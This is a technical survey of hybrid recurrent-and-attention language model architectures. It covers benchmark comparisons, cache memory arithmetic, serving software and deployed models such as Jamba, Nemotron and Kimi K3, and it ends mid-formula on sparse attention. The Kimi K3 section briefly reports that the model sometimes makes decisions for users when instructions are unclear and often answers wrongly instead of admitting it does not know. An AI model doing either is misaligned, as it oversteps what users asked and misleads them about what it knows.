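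Perplexity is also a weak guide to recall. In *Understanding and Enhancing Mamba-Transformer Hybrids for Memory Recall and Language Modeling*, Lee, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained 17 models with the same data and settings. How well a model predicted text correlated strongly with its commonsense reasoning (0.81) but less with its recall (0.54). The Kimi ratio test used texts of only 4,096 tokens, so the ratio that did best there may not be the best for finding a detail in a long document.

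### Tasks on which full attention still leads

Full attention has kept an advantage when a model must combine facts from several documents mixed in with irrelevant ones. Waleffe and colleagues tested this with models they had extended to 32,000 tokens. The transformer scored 48.2 on HotpotQA and 35.5 on 2WikiMQA, while the hybrid scored 41.9 and 29.1. The team suspects that irrelevant documents disrupt the recurrent state because the question comes last. The training data may also have contributed, since the team made long texts by joining unrelated documents, which could have led the recurrent layers to process them as connected.

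The hybrid was also more sensitive to the wording of the prompt. On MuSiQue, another test of this kind, the original hybrid scored between 10.6 and 16.2 depending on small changes in wording, while the transformer scored between 15.3 and 17.7.

On RULER, a set of 13 artificial tests of long texts, the NVIDIA hybrid outscored the transformer 69.9 to 56.5 at 32,000 tokens. Much of this lead comes from one test, in which the model must trace a variable through a chain of assignments. The transformer scored only 0.35 on it because it tended to copy the answer from the worked example in the prompt. Without that test, the lead shrinks from 13.4 points to 7.9. The transformer was better at extracting keywords, scoring 53.5 against the hybrid's 36.5.

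The Kimi hybrid did better than full attention on long texts, averaging 54.5 against 52.2 at 128,000 tokens. Full attention scored higher on Frames (60.5 against 58.8), which requires facts from several sources, on LongBench v2 (36.1 against 35.0) and, after fine-tuning, on the coding test EvalPlus (62.6 against 61.0), although the abstract of *Kimi Linear* describes a sizeable margin for the hybrid on all evaluated tasks. The choice of recurrent layer also mattered, since another hybrid with the same 3:1 ratio, but with Gated DeltaNet instead of KDA, averaged 51.2 on the long texts, below full attention.

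Merrill and colleagues report that Olmo Hybrid scored 14.1 points higher than Olmo 3 on RULER at 64,000 tokens. This gain combines two changes, because the team also removed position information from the hybrid's attention layers but not from Olmo 3's. When both models used the same method to extend their context length, the gain was 6.0 points. At 4,000 tokens, Olmo 3 led 95.8 to 92.8.

All these models are far smaller than the leading ones, with at most about 8 billion active parameters. Tests on them may therefore miss weaknesses such as the reasoning deficits that the Chinese developer MiniMax found in its hybrids at larger scale.

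### Memory for long texts

The case for hybrids on cost is simpler, because most of it follows from the size of the KV cache. Each attention layer stores a key and a value per token for each of its KV heads. There are often fewer of these than query heads, since several query heads can share one key and value. Take a transformer with 60 attention layers, 8 KV heads of size 128 and 2 bytes per number. Every token needs

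2 × 60 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes = 245,760 bytes

and a text of a million tokens needs about 246 GB. This is three times the memory of an NVIDIA H100, a widely used AI chip with 80 GB. A 3:1 hybrid keeps 15 of the attention layers and needs about 61 GB for the same text. The other 45 layers add a fixed state. If each has 64 heads with a state of 128 by 128 numbers at 2 bytes each, the total is

45 × 64 × 128 × 128 × 2 bytes ≈ 0.1 GB

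The hybrid saves about 184,000 bytes per token, so it makes up for the fixed state after roughly 500 tokens.

Other methods can save even more memory. According to the SGLang team's guide to Kimi K3 (SGLang is a program for running language models on servers), MLA stores 1.125 KB per token per layer, while ordinary attention of the same shape would store 48 KB. MLA thus shrinks the cache by a factor of more than 40, even without recurrent layers. If all 93 layers of K3 used MLA, a text of a million tokens would still take about 105 GB on each GPU. With 69 recurrent layers and 24 MLA layers, it takes about 27 GB, plus a fixed state of 54 MB.

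This matters little in a short chat. It matters more for agents, which issue commands and read the results in a loop, because every step makes the text longer. Suppose a coding agent makes 200 tool calls and each adds 2,000 tokens of commands, file contents and error messages. By the end, its history has 400,000 tokens, which take up 98 GB in the transformer above and 25 GB in the hybrid. A server with 1,000 GB left for caches could hold ten such agents with the transformer and forty with the hybrid.

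Smaller caches also make generation faster. To produce a token, the chips read the model's parameters and the cache from memory, which usually takes longer than the arithmetic. They can read the parameters once for all the agents in a batch, but must read each agent's cache separately. The hybrid lets a server fit more agents into a batch and read less for each of them.

### How much faster hybrids run

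The Kimi team measured speed on models with the same number of layers and heads. The hybrid and the full-attention model read prompts of 4,000 to 16,000 tokens at about the same speed. The hybrid was 2.3 times as fast at 512,000 tokens and 2.9 times as fast at a million. Since it keeps a quarter of the full-attention layers, it can never read prompts more than about four times as fast. The gain can be larger in generation because the hybrid's smaller cache also allows bigger batches. *Kimi Linear* reports up to six times the throughput at a million tokens.

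Developers often quote figures for whole systems instead. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a hybrid with 550 billion parameters, 55 billion of them active. With 8,000 tokens of input and 64,000 of output, it generated text 5.9 times as fast as GLM-5.1, 4.8 times as fast as Kimi K2.6 and 1.6 times as fast as Qwen3.5.

These ratios do not isolate the effect of the recurrent layers. NVIDIA ran its own model with TensorRT-LLM, its own serving software, and the other three with vLLM. It also used the best available setting for each model, with or without speculative decoding, a technique that speeds up generation. Nemotron has extra components for speculative decoding, trained with the rest of the model. Its experts work on compressed vectors, and its attention layers have only two KV heads, so each stores a quarter as much per token as a layer with eight KV heads of the same size.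 A transformer could adopt all of these features. The workload also had eight times as much output as input, which favours a model that generates text efficiently.

Other differences work against Nemotron, which has more active parameters than GLM-5.1 (40 billion), Kimi K2.6 (32 billion) or Qwen3.5 (17 billion). The models also differ in ability. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests command-line work, Nemotron scored 56.4 and Kimi K2.6 scored 67.2. Nemotron's speed advantage is smallest over Qwen3.5, which is also a hybrid. This is consistent with recurrent layers explaining part of the larger gaps, but to measure how much they explain, NVIDIA would have to train a transformer version of Nemotron and run it with the same software.

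### Problems in serving hybrids

A model that needs less computation in theory can still be expensive to run if the serving software handles it badly. MiniMax's *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?* estimates that linear attention should start to need less computation than full attention at a few thousand tokens. It then lists three problems that developers have to solve to get this benefit in practice.

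Rounding errors can build up in a hybrid's recurrent layers. To save memory, servers round numbers so that they fit in few bits. They round each key and value in a KV cache once, but they round a recurrent layer's state after every token, and the errors carry forward. For example, 16-bit numbers between 1 and 2 come in steps of about 0.001, so if a layer adds 0.0003 to an entry that holds 1, the result rounds back to 1. A thousand such additions should raise the entry to 1.3 but leave it unchanged. For Nemotron 3 Ultra, NVIDIA addresses this with stochastic rounding, which would round up at random in about 30% of these cases, so that the entry reaches 1.3 on average. NVIDIA still kept the recurrent state at 16 bits per number, while it reduced the KV cache to 8.

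Processed prompts are also harder to reuse in hybrids, because later tokens overwrite the state. Raschka explains in *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes* that such reuse is especially valuable for coding agents, since many runs start from the same code repository and tool-call history. To allow reuse, SGLang never changes a saved state and gives each run its own copy.

Each copy of Kimi K3's state takes up 54 MB per GPU, as much memory as the KV cache for 2,000 tokens, so the server can't save one after every token. If a new prompt matches an old one for the first 50,000 tokens but the last usable copy dates from token 32,000, the model has to reprocess the last 18,000 matching tokens.

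Speculative decoding causes similar trouble. A small draft model proposes several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass. The server keeps the proposals before the first mistake and discards the rest. Since it can't remove the rejected tokens from a recurrent state, it must either save a copy of the state after each proposed token or return to an earlier copy and repeat the accepted updates. LMSYS (2025), an open-source AI research group, described efficient speculative decoding for such models as unsolved in November 2025. Since then, the SGLang team has used speculative decoding to raise K3's speed for a single request from 112.5 to about 423 tokens per second.

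Raschka regards these problems as limits of current software rather than of efficient attention in general. The history of vLLM, as told in PyTorch's *Hybrid Models as First-Class Citizens in vLLM* (2025), supports this view. The original version, V0, allocated KV cache memory in small blocks as requests needed it. It reserved a separate area for recurrent states, and operators had to guess the maximum number of simultaneous requests. The server could run out of memory and crash if the guess was too high, while a low guess reduced the number of users who could run requests at the same time.

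The next version, V1, manages the KV cache and recurrent states from one pool, which required pieces of equal size. In NVIDIA's Nemotron Nano 12B v2, a cache block for 16 tokens takes about 64 KB, while a recurrent state takes about 2.6 MB, or 41 times as much. The developers enlarged the attention blocks to 672 tokens, slightly bigger than the state, and padded the state to match. They then found that the two kinds of layer arranged their data differently in the shared memory, so writing a recurrent state could corrupt a block of the KV cache. They fixed this by changing the arrangement.

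The developers also had to reduce the time the CPU spent launching many small GPU operations, which had slowed hybrids down when there were few users. With all these changes, V1 handled 2% to 18% more text per second than V0 for Nemotron Nano and up to 91% more for a small Granite 4.0 model from IBM. In November 2025, vLLM's reuse of processed prompts was still experimental for hybrids. SGLang supported Kimi K3, including the reuse of prompts, from the day the model came out in 2026. A company that adopts a hybrid now has to write much less of this software itself.

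## Which hybrid models have been deployed

The Israeli company AI21 Labs released the hybrid model Jamba in March 2024, well before serving software handled such models smoothly. At least seven other developers have since released large hybrids.

The table lists their main models, with sizes in billions of parameters. The layer counts exclude feed-forward layers. "Weights" marks open-weight models, and "API" means that customers send requests to a model on someone else's servers.

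| Model | Developer | Released | Total (active) size | Recurrent layer | Recurrent + attention layers | Offered as |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jamba | AI21 | Mar 2024 | 52 (12) | Mamba | 28 + 4 | Weights |
| Jamba 1.5 Large | AI21 | Aug 2024 | 398 (94) | Mamba | 63 + 9 | Weights, Amazon's cloud |
| MiniMax-01 | MiniMax | Jan 2025 | 456 (46) | Lightning Attention | 70 + 10 | Weights, API |
| Hunyuan TurboS | Tencent | Feb 2025 | 560 (56) | Mamba-2 | 57 + 7 | API |
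| Nemotron-H 56B | NVIDIA | Apr 2025 | 56 (all) | Mamba-2 | 54 + 10 | Weights |
| Qwen3-Next | Alibaba | Sep 2025 | 80 (3) | Gated DeltaNet | 36 + 12 | Weights, API |
| Granite 4.0 H-Small | IBM | Oct 2025 | 32 (9) | Mamba-2 | 36 + 4 | Weights, IBM's cloud |
| Kimi Linear | Moonshot AI | Oct 2025 | 48 (3) | KDA | 20 + 7 | Weights |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | NVIDIA | Dec 2025 | 30 (3) | Mamba-2 | 23 + 6 | Weights, API |
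| Qwen3.5 | Alibaba | Feb 2026 | 397 (17) | Gated DeltaNet | 45 + 15 | Weights, API |
| Ling 2.5 | Ant Group | Feb 2026 | 1,000 (63) | Lightning Attention | 7:1 | Weights |
| Nemotron 3 Super | NVIDIA | Mar 2026 | 120 (12) | Mamba-2 | Mostly recurrent | Weights, API |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | NVIDIA | Jun 2026 | 550 (55) | Mamba-2 | Mostly recurrent | Weights, API |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | Jul 2026 | 2,800 (104) | KDA | 69 + 24 | API, weights 11 days later |

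Kimi K3 has 54 times as many parameters as Jamba, which came out 28 months earlier, but the share of attention layers has not fallen. Jamba used attention in one layer out of eight and Granite 4.0 in one out of ten, while Qwen3.5 and Kimi K3 use it in about one out of four. One would expect the share to fall if developers were gradually removing attention. Ling 2.5 uses attention in only one layer out of eight, so developers haven't settled on a single ratio.

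Hunyuan TurboS is the only model in the table whose weights are not public. Outsiders know its layer counts because Tencent published them.

### Jamba, the first at production scale

*Jamba* (Lieber, Lenz et al., 2024) describes a stack of four identical blocks, each with one attention layer and seven Mamba layers. Every second layer has a mixture of 16 experts, two of which run for each token. AI21 chose the 7:1 ratio because, in small experiments, it took the least computation among the ratios that gave the best quality.

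Jamba's main benefit is its small key-value cache. With 256,000 tokens of text, the cache takes up 4 GB, compared with 32 GB for Mixtral 8x7B, a transformer with about as many active parameters. Jamba's cache is smaller because it has only four attention layers, while Mixtral has 32. With its parameters rounded to 8 bits, Jamba can therefore run on a single 80 GB GPU even with more than 128,000 tokens of text.

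In AI21's tests, Jamba and Mixtral were about equally fast on short texts, but Jamba was three times as fast at 128,000 tokens. Their quality was similar, though Mixtral scored slightly higher on several tests, including MMLU (70.6 against 67.4) and the coding test HumanEval (34.8 against 29.3).

Lieber and colleagues call Jamba the first production-grade hybrid of attention and state-space layers. An earlier hybrid, StripedHyena, had 7 billion parameters and performed worse than a transformer of the same size. But the first Jamba was a base model, trained to continue text rather than follow instructions, and its developer, AI21, warned against releasing it to users without further work. A version for customers, Jamba-Instruct, became available on Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's cloud service for AI models, on 25 June 2024, according to AWS's *AI21 Labs' Jamba-Instruct model now available in Amazon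 Bedrock* (2024).

AI21 then scaled the design up nearly eightfold. *Jamba-1.5* (2024) reports that the Large version needs 9 GB of cache for 256,000 tokens, against 80 GB for Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. The team considered switching from the original Mamba to Mamba-2 and compared the two in training runs of 100 billion tokens. Mamba-2 did better on its own, but the original did better when combined with attention. The team guesses that Mamba-2's larger state matters less when attention layers can collect information from the whole text.

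Customers with short texts had little reason to prefer Jamba 1.5 Large to Llama 3.1 70B. It used more parameters per token (94 billion against 70 billion) but scored lower on MMLU (80.0 against 83.6) and HumanEval (71.3 against 80.5). It scored higher (65.4 against 55.7) on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests.

AI21 continued the Jamba line for almost two more years, releasing versions 1.6 and 1.7 and, in October 2025, a model with 3 billion parameters. SiliconANGLE's *A121 Labs' Jamba Reasoning 3B is a powerful tiny model* (2025) reports that the company wanted to move work from data centres to users' own devices. Jamba2 Mini followed in January 2026.

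On 18 May 2026, AI21 announced that it would lay off 110 of its 180 employees and stop selling its models separately. The company said the models were "not a sufficient source of income on their own", in a statement quoted in Globes' *Shashua's AI21 Labs laying off 60% of employees*. AI21 also halted development of Jamba, according to Calcalist's *After AI21 layoffs, Nebius emerges as home for remaining engineers*, and kept only Maestro, a product for managing AI agents. Eight days after the announcement, Amazon listed Jamba 1.5 for retirement. AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* gives 26 November 2026 as the end date, after which requests to the models fail.

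Calcalist mentions that AI21 had not completed a large funding round since 2023, had spread its staff over several products and had to compete with far richer companies, but it doesn't blame the architecture. Industry estimates put AI21's yearly revenue below $50 million, while its competitors Mistral and Cohere had reached annual rates of about $400 million and $200 million. Jamba's smaller cache did not attract enough customers to make up for these problems. But by the time AI21 gave up, much larger companies were using the same basic design.

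### Nemotron-H and NVIDIA's later hybrids

NVIDIA is the most important of these companies for the spread of hybrids, because most developers run their models on its chips and many use its software. *Nemotron-H* (2025) describes models with 8, 47 and 56 billion parameters and builds on the company's matched comparison of Mamba-2 hybrids and transformers.

In Nemotron-H, about 85% of the layers that move information between tokens are recurrent Mamba-2 layers, and the rest use attention. The 56-billion-parameter version has 54 Mamba-2 layers and ten attention layers (84% recurrent), and the 8-billion-parameter version has 24 and four (86%). Attention makes up about 8% of all layers, but this figure overstates the change because the total includes feed-forward layers, which a transformer also has. In the larger version, 54 of the 118 layers are feed-forward. NVIDIA also trained a transformer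 on the same data as the 8-billion-parameter version. The transformer has 32 attention layers and the hybrid has four of the same shape, so the hybrid's key-value cache is one eighth the size.

NVIDIA reports that the larger Nemotron-H models processed up to three times as much text per second as Qwen2.5 72B and Llama 3.1 70B. The test used H100 chips, prompts of 65,536 tokens and answers of 1,024 tokens. For a prompt of this length, Nemotron-H 56B needs about 2.7 GB of cache, compared with about 21 GB for Llama, so it leaves more memory for handling other requests at the same time.

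Part of the speed-up comes from Nemotron-H 56B's smaller size, as it has about a fifth fewer parameters than its two competitors. The 47-billion-parameter version, which NVIDIA made by removing parts of the larger model and retraining the rest, is another 20% faster. The speed comparison also used long prompts and short answers, which favour a model with few attention layers. Nemotron-H 56B beat Llama 3.1 70B in quality on 16 of 17 tasks, but the two models had different training data, so the architecture may have contributed little to this result.

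NVIDIA has kept the hybrid design for its later models. Nemotron 3 Nano, Super and Ultra combine it with a mixture of experts, and Ultra has ten times as many parameters as the largest Nemotron-H. *Nvidia's Nemotron Goes Big* reports that when Ultra was released in June 2026, it was the best open-weight model from a US developer on the Intelligence Index, an average of ten tests by the firm Artificial Analysis. It scored 47.7, well above OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b at 33.3 but below Kimi K2.6, a transformer, at 53.9. Ultra was faster, generating about 183 tokens per second across several providers, around three times as many as Kimi K2.6 or DeepSeek V4 Pro.

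NVIDIA's interests differ from those of a company that makes its money by selling access to its models. *Nvidia's Nemotron Goes Big* points out that NVIDIA sells more chips as more developers build on models tuned for them. NVIDIA can therefore afford to give a model away. Its continued investment in hybrids shows that its engineers consider the design efficient, but not that customers are asking for it.

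### From side projects to main models

Alibaba and Moonshot both tried the hybrid design in a small model first. Alibaba released Qwen3-Next in September 2025 alongside its ordinary Qwen3 models, which used full attention. In February 2026 it released Qwen3.5, which has the same mix of layers as Qwen3-Next and five times as many parameters. In *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs*, Raschka (2026) concludes that the hybrid design had moved into Alibaba's main line of models.

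Moonshot released its small hybrid model, Kimi Linear, in October 2025. The company kept full attention in its flagship models, including the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.5 of January 2026, until it switched to a hybrid design with K3 in July. Alibaba took five months to go from small model to flagship, and Moonshot took nine. Safety researchers who started adapting their tools when the small models appeared would have had that much time before the design reached a leading open-weight model.

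MiniMax used the same hybrid design for two models in a row, the large MiniMax-01 and then MiniMax-M1 in June 2025, but returned to full attention with M2 in October. These two hybrids were therefore not a reliable sign of what the company would build next.

*IBM Granite 4.0*, by Soule and Bergmann, presents three hybrid models and an ordinary transformer with 3 billion parameters, which IBM included for platforms that did not yet support hybrids. Soule and Bergmann report that the hybrids need more than 70% less memory for long inputs and many simultaneous requests. They credit most of the improvement in accuracy to better data and training methods, and note that the small transformer also outperformed IBM's previous 8-billion-parameter model.

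According to Raschka, the main attraction of Ant Group's Ling 2.5 was its efficiency on long texts, though it was not among the strongest models of its time. At 32,000 tokens, it processed 3.5 times as much text per second as Kimi K2, which also has a trillion parameters.

Other developers have adopted KDA, Moonshot's recurrent layer. Z.ai uses it in GLM-5.3-Flash, and *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes an 80-billion-parameter model that combines KDA and full attention in a 3:1 ratio. The model's developers first compared KDA with Gated DeltaNet in models of 5 to 15 billion parameters. KDA lowered the loss by about 0.02 and raised scores by 5 points on MMLU-Pro and by 2 to 6 points on mathematics. This is useful evidence for per-channel decay because it comes from outside Moonshot and from larger models than most earlier comparisons.

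### Kimi K3

Moonshot released K3 through its apps and API on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July. In *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, Raschka calls the model essentially a scaled-up production version of Kimi Linear. K3 has 58 times as many parameters as Kimi Linear and a layer ratio of just under 3:1. *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026), which analyses the downloaded model, confirms that it has 93 layers.

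The following table shows independent results from around the launch, mostly from Artificial Analysis (2026). GDPval-AA ranks models by comparing their work on tasks from fields such as finance, law and healthcare, and a higher rating is better. The two closed models' Intelligence Index scores come from *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works*.

| Model | Weights | Total parameters | Intelligence Index | GDPval-AA rating |
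|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Closed | Undisclosed | 60 | 1,760 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | Undisclosed | 59 | 1,743 |
| Kimi K3 | Open | 2.8 trillion | 57 | 1,668 |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 753 billion | 51 | 1,514 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Open | 1.6 trillion | 44 | – |

The index had changed since Nemotron 3 Ultra's release and now averaged nine tests, so Ultra's 47.7 can't be compared with these scores. K3 led the other open-weight models by six points and scored about the same as two slightly older closed models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. It also completed 53% of the tasks in a test of automated office workflows, the highest score of any model.

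K3 debuted in first place on Arena's web development leaderboard, where developers choose the better of two models' results, with a preliminary rating of 1,679. It was the first Chinese model to lead Arena's coding ranking, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) warned on launch day that early benchmarks and popular demonstrations can overstate how reliable a model is in real work.

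Artificial Analysis found that when K3 should have admitted it did not know an answer, it gave a wrong one 51% of the time, compared with 39% for K2.6. In the Kimi launch post, Moonshot acknowledged that K3 trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall and that users would notice the difference. It also warned that K3 sometimes makes decisions for users when their instructions are unclear.

K3 shows that a model can use full attention in only a quarter of its layers and still outperform every other open-weight model on a broad set of tests. Before July 2026, the evidence for this came from much smaller models or from hybrids that ranked below the best transformers. K3's high rank doesn't show that recurrent layers made it more capable, because much else changed too. The model has 2.8 times as many parameters as K2.6 and uses about three times as many for each token. Moonshot also changed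 the training data, the experts and the connections between layers. It estimates that all the changes together made training about 2.5 times as efficient as for K2, but it doesn't separate the contribution of KDA.

K3 is also expensive. Moonshot charges $15 per million output tokens, almost four times the $4 it charged for K2.6. Artificial Analysis calculated an average cost of $0.94 per task on its index, close to the $1.04 for GPT-5.6 Sol and far above the $0.32 for GLM-5.2 and $0.04 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Moonshot recommends running K3 on systems with at least 64 linked accelerator chips, which few organisations have. Recurrent layers reduce the memory needed for long texts, but the system still has to hold all 2.8 trillion parameters.

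Moonshot released the next version, K3.1 Pro, on 4 November 2026. K3.1 Pro keeps the 69 KDA layers but uses a different form of attention in the other 24.

### Release and actual use

Anyone can download most of the models in the table, and Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, publishes monthly download counts. In April 2026, AI21's page there showed 13,700 downloads for Jamba 1.5 Mini, then 20 months old, and only about 1,600 for its newest successor, Jamba2 Mini. One version of Jamba Large 1.7 had a single download. These counts exclude customers who used the models through an API, and one download can serve many users or none. Still, they fit AI21's statement a month later that its models did not earn enough.

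Availability in a large cloud service is also weak evidence. Amazon offered Jamba for more than two years, but at the end Jamba 1.5 Mini ran in only one of its regions, according to AWS's *Jamba 1.5 Mini*. Amazon's schedule for retiring the model also includes many transformers, such as Llama 3.1 and Mistral 7B, so the decision isn't a judgement on hybrids. IBM names the consulting firm EY and the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin as early testers of Granite 4.0, which shows interest from large companies but not regular use.

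The most direct usage figures come from OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests on to many models. According to Raschka, MiniMax M2.5 was used far more there than GLM-5 or Kimi K2.5 in February 2026. None of the three has recurrent layers. M2.5 has a particularly conventional design, with full attention in every layer, and Raschka attributes its popularity partly to its small size and low price. OpenRouter's figures cover only part of the market, because many people use a model through its developer's own service. The ranking also predates Kimi K3 by five months.

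Some indirect evidence points to heavier use of the newest hybrids. Moonshot says that its API can reuse stored prompts for more than 90% of the input in coding work, and that it contributed code to vLLM so that this would also work with KDA. A company has little reason to do this engineering for a model that few people use. Alibaba's switch to a hybrid may matter more than any single release. Raschka considers Qwen3 probably one of the most widely used families of open-weight models. Its successor, Qwen3.5, comes in several sizes, so people who upgrade will start using a hybrid whether or not they care about its architecture.

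Many suppliers offer hybrid models, and several companies run them for paying customers, but public figures don't show that hybrids handle a large share of the world's AI use. An estimate of that share would need to include closed models, which have most of the users, and their developers rarely publish architectures.

### The distance to the strongest closed models

In July 2026, K3 was three points behind Claude Fable 5 on the Intelligence Index. The UK AI Security Institute measures the gap between open-weight and closed models in time, which is easier to interpret than points. In a July 2026 study reported by NDTV, it found that leading open-weight models performed about as well as closed models from four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025. The institute measured the recent gap using GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which both scored below K3 on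 the index, so K3 was probably closer to four months behind than seven when it came out.

Both sides have released new models since then. In November 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, and Moonshot released K3.1 Pro. As of December 2026, the best hybrids with known architectures still trail the strongest publicly available closed models, and four to seven months remains a reasonable estimate of the gap.

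This gap reflects differences between companies more than differences between architectures. The developers of the closed models have more computing power and different data, and some of their models could also be hybrids. Claude Fable 5 outperforming K3 is therefore not evidence that full attention is better or that the leading companies have rejected recurrent layers.

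## Developers who turned back, and the rival route of sparse attention

A company that releases a hybrid may not stay with the design. The Chinese developer MiniMax changed its attention layers twice in 17 months. MiniMax-01 (January 2025) was a hybrid, M2 (October 2025) used full attention in every layer, and M3 (June 2026) uses sparse attention, which keeps the record of earlier tokens but reads only a small part of it at each step. Neither MiniMax-01 nor M2 was a good guide to the company's next design.

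### From a pure linear model to M2

*Kimi 和 DeepSeek，为什么出现在同一张模型架构图里？* (Li, 2026), a Chinese press account of these decisions, begins in late 2023. The researcher Zhong Yiran had worked on linear attention since 2021, had scaled it to models of 15 billion parameters, and wanted a company to try it at a much larger size. Zhong put the chance of success at nearly 99%, but guessed that MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, put it closer to 50%. The project would take more than 80% of MiniMax's research and development resources.

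MiniMax first hoped to use far less full attention than it did. A purely linear model of about 15 billion parameters came close to a transformer, but larger ones had trouble finding exact details in long texts. The team therefore put one full-attention layer after every seven Lightning Attention layers. It ran about 3,700 pre-training experiments with different sizes and layouts before it began training the 456-billion-parameter model in mid-2024. Zhong later called the hybrid a fallback.

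The next problem was multi-hop reasoning, in which a model has to chain several facts together. For example, a contract might name the tenant on page 2, the tenant's parent company in an annex, and the bank that guarantees the parent's debts on a third page. Identifying the tenant's ultimate guarantor then takes three hops. If a model finds each fact 95% of the time, and the errors are independent, it gets all three right 86% of the time and a chain of ten right only 60% of the time. A loss of recall that hardly shows in a test of single facts can therefore make a model much less accurate on long chains.

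### Why the benchmarks did not show the loss

On the usual benchmarks of the time (MMLU, BBH, MATH and LongBench), MiniMax's hybrids looked as good as full attention. Their weakness in multi-hop reasoning became clear only at a larger scale. The team then developed tests that needed less computation and were meant to predict this weakness, and improved the hybrid until it seemed to match full attention on them. But nobody knew whether the tests would still predict real performance in an even larger model, or whether the hybrid had other weaknesses that no test covered. Harder tasks also take far more computation to show a statistically significant difference, and a change in the training data can reverse a result from the month before. Full attention needed more computation than the hybrid, but its behaviour was better known.

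MiniMax has published no scores for the multi-hop deficit. Its technical report, *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), gives figures for a different hybrid, which combined full attention with sliding-window layers that read only nearby tokens. Those figures also show a weakness that standard benchmarks missed. The hybrid scored 85.6 on MMLU against 85.5 for full attention, and the two tied on MATH. Both also scored 99 at picking out the most common words in a text of 32,000 tokens. With 128,000 tokens, full attention scored 90 and the hybrid 72.

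After fine-tuning, the results were mixed. Full attention led on the software-engineering test SWE-bench Verified (54.7 against 50.2) and on simulated customer service for a telecom company (32.5 against 21.0), but the hybrid led on the equivalent test for a shop (67.5 against 62.3). Raschka calls the outcome more nuanced than a simple win for full attention. VentureBeat described it as definitive, which overstates the results.

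The way MiniMax built its sliding-window models may explain part of the loss. It converted models already trained with full attention by training them further, and found that the heads that retrieve distant text had formed early and that later training could hardly change them. Xiaomi got a better result with a similar design. According to the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), Xiaomi's sliding-window hybrids matched or beat full attention once each head had a learned way to attend to little or nothing. MiniMax denies that the lack of this feature caused the loss in its models.

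At least one of these deficits can also appear in smaller models. In 2024, NVIDIA's 8-billion-parameter hybrid had already fallen behind on questions that combine facts from several documents. A small experiment can reveal this kind of weakness if someone tests for it, but it can't show how large the weakness will be in a model fifty times the size.

### How other researchers read the decision

Many people took MiniMax's October 2025 post to mean that efficient attention had failed. Scholak (2025), in *Trouble in LA LA Land*, objected that the company had said only that efficient attention was not yet ready to beat full attention in a production system. Scholak's team was betting on hybrids, so this reading was not neutral, but it matches the post, in which MiniMax said it was still working on efficient attention and expected its benefits to grow.

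Scholak also argued that the right choice depends on the workload. For a single long chain of reasoning, a developer can keep full attention and use a method called Delethink, in which the model reasons in chunks of 8,000 tokens and carries only the last part of each chunk into the next. Compute then grows in proportion to the length of the reasoning. M2 can't use Delethink across a long conversation because it performs worse without its reasoning from earlier turns. Its history keeps growing, and each new turn takes more compute. Scholak expected hybrids to work better for this kind of workload, with a search procedure choosing which layers keep full attention. NVIDIA had used this approach in Jet-Nemotron, which kept full attention in only three of its 36 layers, but that model had just 4 billion parameters.

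Moonshot released Kimi Linear within days of MiniMax's post, and Kimi K3 has since shown that a hybrid can work at 2.8 trillion parameters. This weakens the case that recurrent layers generally fail at scale, but it doesn't show that MiniMax misjudged its own model. MiniMax-01 had a simpler recurrent layer, with a fixed decay and no delta rule, and used full attention in one layer in eight, compared with about one in four in K3. Either difference could explain why K3 did better, and no published experiment separates their effects.

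Scholak was right about the pressure from long conversations but, in MiniMax's case, wrong about the remedy. By 2026 agents were working through dozens of rounds of searches, code and error messages, and MiniMax decided that full attention required too much computation. Its M3 model has 428 billion parameters and uses sparse attention in 57 of its 60 layers, none of which is recurrent. The company says M3 uses about a twentieth as much computation per token as the previous generation when the text has a million tokens.

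### How sparse attention selects tokens

The Chinese lab DeepSeek introduced the best-known version, DeepSeek Sparse Attention (DSA), in its V3.2 model. Tan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models*, a survey from Alibaba, describe how it works. For each new token, a DSA layer does the following:

1. A small extra component, the indexer, computes several short queries q₁, q₂, … from the current token. It compares them with a short index key k that the layer has stored for every earlier token. The score of earlier token u is the sum of wₕ · max(0, qₕ·kᵤ) over the indexer's heads, where the weights wₕ also depend on the current token.
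2. The layer selects the tokens with the highest scores, up to a fixed number.
3. Ordinary softmax attention runs on the full keys and values of the selected tokens and gives all other tokens a weight of zero.

Developers can't train the indexer with the usual training signal, because each token is either selected or not, and a tiny change in a token's score normally doesn't affect the selection. They instead train the indexer to imitate the main layer's attention weights, first while that layer still attends to every token. They then switch to sparse attention and train the whole model to work with it.

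MiniMax's version selects blocks of tokens instead of single ones, since a chip reads neighbouring data faster. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (Lai, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses blocks of 128 tokens and selects 16 of them, always including the current block, so each query reads at most 2,048 tokens. A block's score is the highest score of any token in it. Alibaba's Qwen Sparse Attention (QSA) uses blocks of only four tokens and averages the index keys in each block before scoring it.

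The choice between a maximum and an average matters when one important token is surrounded by unimportant ones. Suppose the four tokens in block A match the query with scores of 0.1, 0.2, 3.0 and 0.1, and all four in block B score 1.0. Block A ranks higher by maximum (3.0 against 1.0), but B ranks higher by average (1.0 against 0.85), so a layer that uses the average may miss the one strong match. In return, QSA has only a quarter as many index keys to compare.

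### What sparse attention saves

Lai and colleagues give formulas for the cost of reading a text of N tokens. With the head counts in their experiment, and index keys of 128 numbers (the size that reproduces their published result), the operations per layer are

full attention: 16,384·N²
sparse attention: 512·N² + 67,108,864·N

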